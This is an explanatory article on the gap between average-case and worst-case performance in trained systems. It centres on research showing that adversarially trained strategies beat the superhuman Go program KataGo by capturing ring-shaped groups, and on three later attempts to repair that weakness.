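# Superhuman average performance and worst-case exploitability in trained systems

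## What average-case and worst-case performance measure

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. But it loses more than 97% of its games against a strategy that most amateur players can defeat.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that strategy in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) and described its success as a gap between average-case and worst-case performance. *Average-case performance* is a system's expected score over the inputs or opponents it normally meets. *Worst-case performance* is its lowest score on any allowed input or against any allowed opponent. Training has raised average-case performance quickly in many fields, and research on game programs, image classifiers and language models has tested whether worst-case performance rises with it.

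In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it, then takes the group off the board.

### Averages, worst cases and exploitability

Take a system $f$ and an input $x$, and let the loss $\ell(f,x)$ be 0 when the system handles $x$ correctly and 1 when it fails. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that $x$ turns up in ordinary use. The average loss is

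$$L_{\text{avg}}(f)=\sum_x D(x)\,\ell(f,x),$$

so each failure counts in proportion to how often it comes up. For the worst case, choose a set $S$ of inputs that an opponent may present, and take the largest loss in it:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{x\in S}\ell(f,x).$$

This formula does not include the probabilities $D(x)$, so a single failing input in $S$ brings the worst-case loss to 1, however rare that input is. A claim about the worst case therefore means little without a definition of $S$. For an image classifier, $S$ might be every picture that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and for a Go program it is every sequence of legal moves.

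In a two-player game the "input" is an opponent, and the natural measure is *exploitability*. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard formula for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}u(\tau,\sigma)-v^{*}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fixed strategy being evaluated, $\tau$ is any strategy the rules permit its opponent, and $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is the opponent's average score. The value of the game, $v^{*}$, is what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. The $\tau$ that maximizes $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is the *best response* to $\sigma$. If a strategy has zero exploitability, no opponent can earn more than $v^{*}$ against it on average.

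Rock-paper-scissors makes a small example. Score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so that the value of the game is 0. A player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The opponent has three pure replies:

| Reply | Wins | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

No mix of replies scores higher than the best single reply, so the opponent does best by playing paper every time, and the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.1. Over 1,000 games, the opponent can expect to finish about 100 points ahead. But against an opponent who picks at random, the rock-heavy player averages exactly 0, as a perfect player would, so a tournament full of random opponents would never reveal the weakness.

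The best response to one opponent can be a poor strategy overall. Here the best response is to always play paper, but anyone who notices this can play scissors and win every game. "Always paper" therefore has an exploitability of 1, ten times that of the player it beats.

### Why rankings can mislead

Rock-paper-scissors is also the simplest case of *non-transitivity*, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Wang and colleagues found such a cycle in Go: their strategy beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the strategy. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle because they give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Earlier work had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make the top ratings fairly reliable, but the cycle with KataGo is a reason not to rely on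 that.

Even without a cycle, a match result can hide how much a player could lose to a different opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, using a standard form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The agent lost 0.72 units a game against a near-perfect opponent, but would have lost about 2.4 against the best response to its play. By the second measure, it was marginally worse than an agent that picked its actions at random. The two losses differ because a near-perfect opponent plays to avoid being exploited rather than to exploit a particular player's mistakes.

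### One failure in 10,000 games

Suppose a program wins 9,999 of every 10,000 games against ordinary opponents. Its average score is 0.9999, and fixing the fault that causes its losses would raise that by 0.0001. A tester who plays 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of never seeing a loss. The tester would need to play roughly 30,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Whether an opponent can exploit this fault depends on its cause. If the program has a random lapse in one game out of 10,000, whatever is on the board, the fault is a chance error, and an opponent who knows about it still has to wait for the lapse. If the program always misjudges one kind of position, which ordinary games reach once in 10,000 times, the fault is a *blind spot*. The program's average score in ordinary games is 0.9999 in both cases, but an opponent who can steer every game into the blind spot wins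 them all, and the score falls to 0.

Steering a Go game toward particular positions is hard because the program chooses half of the moves. But a deployed program usually follows a fixed strategy, so the attacker can practice against a copy, learn how the program tends to reply, and keep the lines of play that lead to the intended positions.

### How an AlphaZero-style program works

KataGo descends from AlphaZero, a program built at DeepMind. AlphaZero starts from random play and learns with no knowledge of a game beyond its rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It has a neural network, a tree search that uses the network, and a training loop in which the program plays against itself.

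The network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The policy, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability to each possible move. The value, $v$, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero and KataGo use one network for both outputs, though some programs use separate policy and value networks.

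Before each move the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It begins at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its averages for every move along the path. Then it starts again from the top. Each pass is roughly one *visit*, and AlphaZero made 800 passes per move in training. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which KataGo picks a path. At each step it takes the move $c$ with the highest

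$$\text{PUCT}(c)=V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}.$$

$V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions already examined beyond move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy assigns to $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier passes through $c$. The sum runs over all candidate moves $c'$. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that have high probability under the policy but have so far been searched relatively little.

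The bonus is large only for moves to which the policy assigns a relatively high probability. After 1,000 passes, the bonus for an untried move is about 3.5 if its policy probability is 0.1, but about 0.035 if the probability is 0.001. So a search can miss a decisive reply for a long time if the network gives that reply a very low probability.

Search corrects many of a network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's search averages over the network's errors, which tend to cancel out over a large set of positions. Older chess programs used a minimax search, which assumes the best move for each side in turn and so can carry the largest error back to the root. Averaging works well when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. It helps much less with a blind spot, where the network errs in the same direction on every position of a certain kind, because those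 errors don't cancel out.

Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves by search, and records the positions along with the final result $z$. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. In the middle term, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of search visits each move received, and the policy learns to predict these shares. The last term, with its small constant $\lambda$, penalizes large parameters. The improved network then guides the next games.

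### What the training signal rewards

KataGo draws its training examples uniformly from a window of recent self-play positions, which grew to about 22 million by the end of the main run that Wu described. The training objective is therefore an average of the kind defined above, with self-play supplying the distribution $D$, and each kind of position counts in proportion to how often it appears in the window. If a kind makes up one position in 100,000, the network can get every such position completely wrong and add at most 0.00004 to the average of the squared term, since $(z-v)^2$ never exceeds 4. Training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct these errors unless the same change also reduces errors on more common positions.

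The program's own play also determines what enters the window. If neither copy heads for a certain kind of position, no games will correct the network's evaluation of it. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a program trained against its current self can overfit, which here means learning to handle its own habits. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to unexploitable strategies, but not every practical version has this guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest self cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors.

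Developers know about this narrowness and add variety to counter it. At the start of each full training search, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search tries unexpected moves. Games that always begin from the opening position also give little training on positions deep in the game, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) cites earlier research on this problem. One response is to start some self-play games from archived positions, an approach that *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) includes among its sources of ideas. These measures widen the distribution, but the objective is still an average over it.

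No amount of widening could cover the whole game. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $1.74\times10^{172}$ according to MathWorld's *Go*. The usual figure of $10^{172}$ Go positions comes from this count, but it is an upper bound, because a legal position requires every group to have an empty point beside it. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, which is about $2.08\times10^{170}$, or 1.2% of the total.

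The main run that Wu described produced 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. By 2026, the volunteer project that has continued the work since 2020 had reached 95.3 million training games and 4.74 billion rows of data, according to the KataGo website. At one position per row, that is about one legal position in every $4\times10^{160}$. Including a thousand searched positions for each one recorded would only change the exponent to 157.

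These ratios can mislead, because most legal positions are scatters of stones that no sensible game would produce, and a network can judge a position well without having seen it. KataGo's strength is evidence that its learning generalises to a great many new positions. But the count does show that KataGo relies on generalisation to judge nearly every position, and average results give little information about where that generalisation fails.

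### Superhuman play and perfect play

Kong and colleagues distinguish *superhuman* play, which is stronger than human play in practice, from *perfect* play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position, as determined by an exact solver. Such solvers exist for small games such as Connect Four but not for Go on a full board.

Even without a solver, match results can show that strong Go programs are imperfect. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against a version of the earlier program AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero won 31 games and lost 19 as White, and won 29 and lost 21 as Black. Go with the usual scoring has no draws, so one colour must win under perfect play. If that colour is White, AlphaZero made a losing mistake in each of the 19 games it lost as White; if it is Black, AlphaZero did so in each of the 21 games it lost as Black. AlphaZero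 therefore made a losing mistake in at least 19 games, and by the same reasoning its opponent made one in at least 29.

It is unsurprising that a superhuman Go program can lose to some opponents. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play is computationally infeasible. They expected self-play to have found and removed most weaknesses that were easy to find, but how hard the rest would be to find was an open question.

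Exploitability alone doesn't measure how well a program usually plays. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. No one can compute exact exploitability for Go either, because finding a true best response requires searching the entire game tree. That search is barely feasible for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points.

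Timbers and colleagues proposed training an attacker instead. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, the victim becomes part of the environment, and the attacker can search for a good reply with ordinary reinforcement learning. Whatever the attacker wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and the amount of training it needs indicates how hard the weakness is to find. A failed attack proves little, since a better attacker might succeed. A successful attacker may simply be the stronger player, so Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity. An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

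## How a weak strategy beats KataGo at Go

The strategy that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo by capturing one very large group of stones. The empty points next to a group, which an opponent must fill to capture it, are its *liberties*. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses completely. The opponent can usefully play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is therefore safe, because filling one always leaves the other. Players call a group *dead* if it can't make two eyes, connect to a safe group or capture its way out. Dead stones stay on the board until someone captures them or the game ends, which happens when both players pass in succession.

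### KataGo against the world's best player

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He began each game with two stones on the board, a head start worth about 18 points. He had asked for them because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. KataGo won the first game. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, but he told reporters he still couldn't be confident of beating the program consistently with two stones, The Korea Times reported. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with the same head start, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

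KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours a game. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리* reports these conditions and adds that KataGo had often beaten professionals who started with three or even four stones.

Shin used no exploit, as far as the press accounts show. In the second game he followed a well-known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board, and later cut KataGo's large central group in two (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). In the third game he avoided complicated fights and concentrated on territory, as strong players normally do to protect a lead.

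Wang and colleagues attacked an older KataGo network, the strongest with a reliable rating when they ran their experiments in 2022. They estimated that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that at around 128 visits per move it overtakes the best humans. At 512 visits its estimated Elo rating is more than 600 points above the top human's, which corresponds to winning about 98% of games. These estimates link results from several programs, so they depend on ratings being transitive at this level.

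### Training against a fixed opponent

The attack needs a copy of KataGo that the attacker can run as often as necessary. Wang and colleagues let their adversary query KataGo's network on any position, but not read the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. The network was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

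The adversary is trained much as KataGo was, except that it plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. Its network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The network starts from random parameters and at first loses almost every game. It still learns from these losses because it is also trained to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end.

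The search had to change too. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses one network to predict the moves of both sides, which makes sense when a program plays itself. But the adversary's network would be a poor guide to KataGo's replies, so Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own policy on KataGo's turns. From a position $x$ in the search tree, the next step is

$$
\text{next}(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_c\ \text{PUCT}(c) & \text{if the adversary is to move,}\\[4pt] \text{a random draw from } \mathbf{p}_{\text{KataGo}}(x) & \text{if KataGo is to move.}\end{cases}
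$$

PUCT is the selection rule that KataGo uses, slightly modified here so that its averages cover the adversary's own turns and finished games.

Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that one good reply would defeat. An ordinary search rejects the trap once it finds that reply. But if KataGo's policy gives the reply a probability of only 1%, the trap works about 99 times in 100 in the adversary's search and is rated highly. The adversary can therefore choose moves that would be terrible against most opponents.

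Sampling moves directly from KataGo's policy models its play accurately only when it plays without search. A more accurate version runs a full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues used direct sampling, which requires less computation, for their main results and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

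A random network has almost no chance against a finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against weaker opponents. KataGo's developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. Wang and colleagues trained their strongest adversary against eleven of these in order, all playing without search, and moved to the next whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the last snapshot, they increased that snapshot's search in stages to 131,072 visits per move. For most of this phase, they required a 75% win rate before each increase.

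### The passing attack

The first adversary wins by ending the game early. It secures one corner and lets KataGo take most of the rest of the board, but leaves some of its own stones scattered through KataGo's area. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer scores the board without the players agreeing on which stones are dead. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones and no one else's. The adversary's scattered stones stop KataGo's territory from counting, so the adversary's corner is enough to win. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily.

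This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

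KataGo lost under rules that were at least as common in its training as any other set. Some people suspected that it was only following the human custom of passing once a game is clearly won, but Wang and colleagues had disabled the optional features that encourage this. A small amount of search, 32 visits per move, was enough to stop the adversary from exploiting KataGo.

The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is already permanently its own. In a new test against the patched version, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games. The patched KataGo was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits.

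But the patch created a new fault. In a *seki*, a local standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, passing is often the right choice, but the patched program had to move. Another adversary, trained from a different starting point, learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against a version of KataGo patched to block the passing exploit. This eventually produced the *cyclic attack*, a strategy named for the ring-shaped group of stones it captures.

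The strategy took a long time to appear. Early in training, the adversary beat weak snapshots of KataGo by exploiting miscounted liberties, but the team's Go expert could not identify a consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties. It relied mainly on rings from around 270 million steps, but struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million.

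The paper examines one game in detail. The adversary plays White against the patched KataGo, which plays Black and searches 1,600 visits per move. White's first moves are poor, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rises above 90% before move 10. A strong human playing Black would also expect to win from there.

At move 20, White starts to build a small square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspected that this helps White later because KataGo is already so strong in the centre that it ignores White's moves there.

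White begins to use the apparently dead stones at move 74. Over more than the next hundred moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left and leads KataGo to connect them in a ring, with white stones both inside and outside. A ring has no special protection in Go, and this one is in danger unless KataGo plays a move to defend it.

Until White's move 189, KataGo has many chances to save the ring with a straightforward move. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find such a move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Move 189 removes the last way to save the ring, and KataGo has no realistic chance to recover in the 109 moves that follow.

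In games the adversary wins, KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change much more slowly. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play.

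The strongest cyclic adversary achieved these results:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The attack also works on unpatched KataGo, so it does not depend on some odd behaviour that the patch introduced. The games tend to end in lopsided scores. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, where KataGo uses ten million visits, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives KataGo most of the board to build the trap, so it has very little left if the attack fails.

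Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It required about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on, but the later games needed a lot of computation because the victim was searching so deeply. Much of the adversary's training produced only small gains, since a snapshot that had used 7.6% of KataGo's training computation already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

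### How far more search helps

The attack wins less often when KataGo searches more. Its win rate falls from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million, a drop too large to explain by chance. The difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, since each rate comes from 50 games and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 69–91% and 58–84%.

Some of this improvement might come from differences in style, because a program that searches more could build fewer rings. To test whether its judgement also improves, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

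These positions came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 games where KataGo used little search, an average of 6.4 moves separated its last chance to save the game from the capture of the ring. In 25 games where it used ten million visits, the average was 8.4. A longer gap means KataGo has to search further ahead to find the capture. Until the search reaches the capture, most of the evaluations it averages come from a network that rates the ring as safe.

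Wang and colleagues then took five lost positions from games played at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a way out. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments, and even ten million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For comparison, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations per move in the Seoul match.

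More search doesn't help the adversary in the same way. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits brought no improvement. In four of the ten losses that the expert examined, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes occurred because the adversary's search used a low-compute model of KataGo, which predicted that KataGo would not defend when KataGo's actual search was about to find the defence.

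### Beginners beat the adversary

The adversary is a weak Go player. One co-author, a novice at the game, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then ran it for a month as a public bot on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary's search predicted these opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a beginner, and this gave them an advantage that KataGo lacked. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model would have changed much, because the adversary's skill barely carried over even between versions of KataGo. Adversaries that beat the final network did poorly even against a far weaker early snapshot.

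### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained on. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Both are independent programs in the AlphaZero style. An earlier, weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Its win rates were low, but a player of its general strength should win almost no games against either program.

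A person can carry out the attack much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without computer help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a bot that another user had built on KataGo. That bot was the strongest available there at the time. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when their searches used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

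Pelrine starts with a small group of his own stones for the program to surround. He then surrounds the resulting ring and tries to make its capture certain before the program defends it, while keeping enough territory elsewhere that the capture wins him the game. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had arranged the stones by move 95 so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring, which helped him set up the capture.

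He also gave the KGS bot a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had several holes at move 141. The bot could easily have saved its group or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described similar wins on a livestream in August 2026. He said people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones, and that such wins come from a bug rather than real strength. The source, iFeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), is a user's post with no game records, so it adds his opinion but no new evidence about the attack.

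### Whether the attack is a fair test

One could reasonably object that this contest was unfair, because the adversary had about a million practice games against an opponent that could not change. No human champion has to defend a title under those conditions. The objection is correct if the question is who plays better Go. The adversary plays at a beginner's level, and nothing in the results suggests that Pelrine is a better player than Shin.

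The definition of exploitability allows an adversary unlimited practice against a victim whose strategy never changes. These conditions are realistic for KataGo, since players on public servers meet the same unchanging bots repeatedly and adjust to them. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about the bots' ratings on KGS. It is harder to test whether people have similar weaknesses, since a person notices a losing pattern and changes how they play.

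The million games were also needed only to discover the weakness. Pelrine learned the method from game records and beat a KGS bot without access to its internal evaluations. If the adversary had only memorised long sequences of moves that work against one network, Pelrine could not have turned them into a general plan and used it against different programs.

Opponents also prepare for each other in ordinary competition. According to Son, Shin spent a month preparing for KataGo and still wanted a two-stone handicap. He probably faced a later version, partly trained on ring positions, so his result doesn't show what the same preparation would have achieved in 2022. But many strong players had studied KataGo by then. It had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts practiced against it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of these players had exploited either weakness before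 the adversaries found it.

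## Three attempts to repair Go programs

David Wu began training KataGo against ring attacks in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested his repair and two of their own. All three helped against the original attack but failed against an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker develops against the repaired program.

Go ought to be a favourable setting for repairs. A player has at most 362 options each turn, counting a pass, so an attacker has much less freedom than someone who can alter every pixel of an image. The game is also zero-sum, so perfect play would hold up against every opponent, and playing well in ordinary games doesn't conflict in principle with resisting attacks. The programs are far more skilled than people, and their weakness is well understood. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who knows the cyclic attack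 can easily tell a novice how to defend against it.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues replace exploitability with three measures that account for how hard a weakness is to find and how easily a person would avoid it.

A program has *human robustness* if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The formal test, given in the earlier, full version of the paper (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), involves a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's moves to a human player. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer chooses which moves to hand over because no amateur could improve on KataGo's moves in general. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. Some beginners, for example, rush to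 capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but happens to stop an adversary from using those stones later.

*Training-compute robustness* is the smallest amount of computation that produces a successful attacker. If $C(\alpha)$ is the computation needed to train an attacker $\alpha$, then for a program $\pi$

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

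where $\alpha$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. No one can check every possible way of training an attacker, so an experiment can only give an upper limit. One limit is available without any experiment: a copy of $\pi$ wins half its games against $\pi$, so at $p=0.5$ the measure can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself. An attack is interesting if it costs much less than that.

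*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this rate with how quickly each program improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. A program does poorly on this measure if it needs more extra search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy.

### Starting games from ring positions

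To repair KataGo, Wu started some of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. He wrote the first positions by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy, and they accounted for 0.08% of games. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo played both sides from these positions as usual, so the results could correct its evaluations.

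Wu reported in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's evaluations had changed dramatically in many ring positions after two months. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary even without search. With further training, KataGo stopped losing to that adversary. But after Wang and colleagues resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

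Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They started from an early snapshot of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, so that the search might find a different attack. The resulting *gift attack* won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. They estimated that this network is superhuman at 64 visits.

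In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly places two stones where the adversary can capture them. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the *superko* rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves it forbids. Even without the rule, the exchange wouldn't have benefited KataGo.

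In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu described the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, in both the policy and the value. He estimated that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so self-play would have few chances to correct the blind spot. Search corrects it fairly easily, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions, so the ring training probably didn't cause the blind spot.

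A retrained ring attack also still worked, winning 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack was winning 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network further, this time against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 processor, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped.

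### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only add kinds of ring that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between training an attacker and training a defender.

They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim first. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Once its win rate levelled off, they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

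In every round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on when it searched 256 positions per move. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training window was large enough to hold games from every round. But it rarely won 100% of games, even though these adversaries are weak players, and it still lost many games when it searched only four positions per move.

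The researchers then tested the final victim against the ninth adversary, which had trained against this victim but had not been used to train it. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed in the size and location of the ring and, above all, in the adversary's own group inside it. One built a very large inner group, while the last favoured a tiny diamond. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can defend against nearly all of them by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The victim did not generalise this well from its training, and small changes to the shape made it vulnerable again.

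An outside attacker would probably see only the finished program, not the versions from earlier rounds. To simulate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone. One of them, the *atari attack*, takes its name from the Go term for stones that an opponent can capture on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The atari attack uses a shape called a *bamboo joint*, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The adversary leads the victim to build a ring that includes several of these joints. In one sample game on *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary then threatens to split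 a joint. The victim could capture one of the many stones the adversary has left in atari, but it fills the gap instead and loses the whole ring on the next move.

When the victim used 4,096 visits, however, the atari attack won only 4% of games. The other new adversary, which passes on its first few moves, saw its win rate fall from 91% at 512 victim visits to 5% at 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits, but their wins weren't due only to searching more than the victim. When Tseng and colleagues cut these two adversaries and the gift attack to 64 visits, all three still won between 55% and 91% of games against a victim using 512.

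It is hard to tell whether longer training would have made the atari attack work against deeper search. Its progress had stalled when the researchers stopped, but the original adversary had also progressed slowly before it abruptly learned to beat deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final victim has a weakness at 65,536 visits, even if these two attackers failed to find it.

The defence also made the program slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the network it started from, a difference of about 107 Elo points, but it was still clearly superhuman.

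### A program built on a vision transformer

KataGo and the other programs that the original attack beat use *convolutional* networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and pass it across the board layer by layer. Wu had suggested that this design might lead a network to evaluate groups by local clues. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches and can combine information from any of them within a single layer.

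Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation, but with enough search it reached the level of top professionals. At 65,536 visits it peaked at ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers eventually fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training games.

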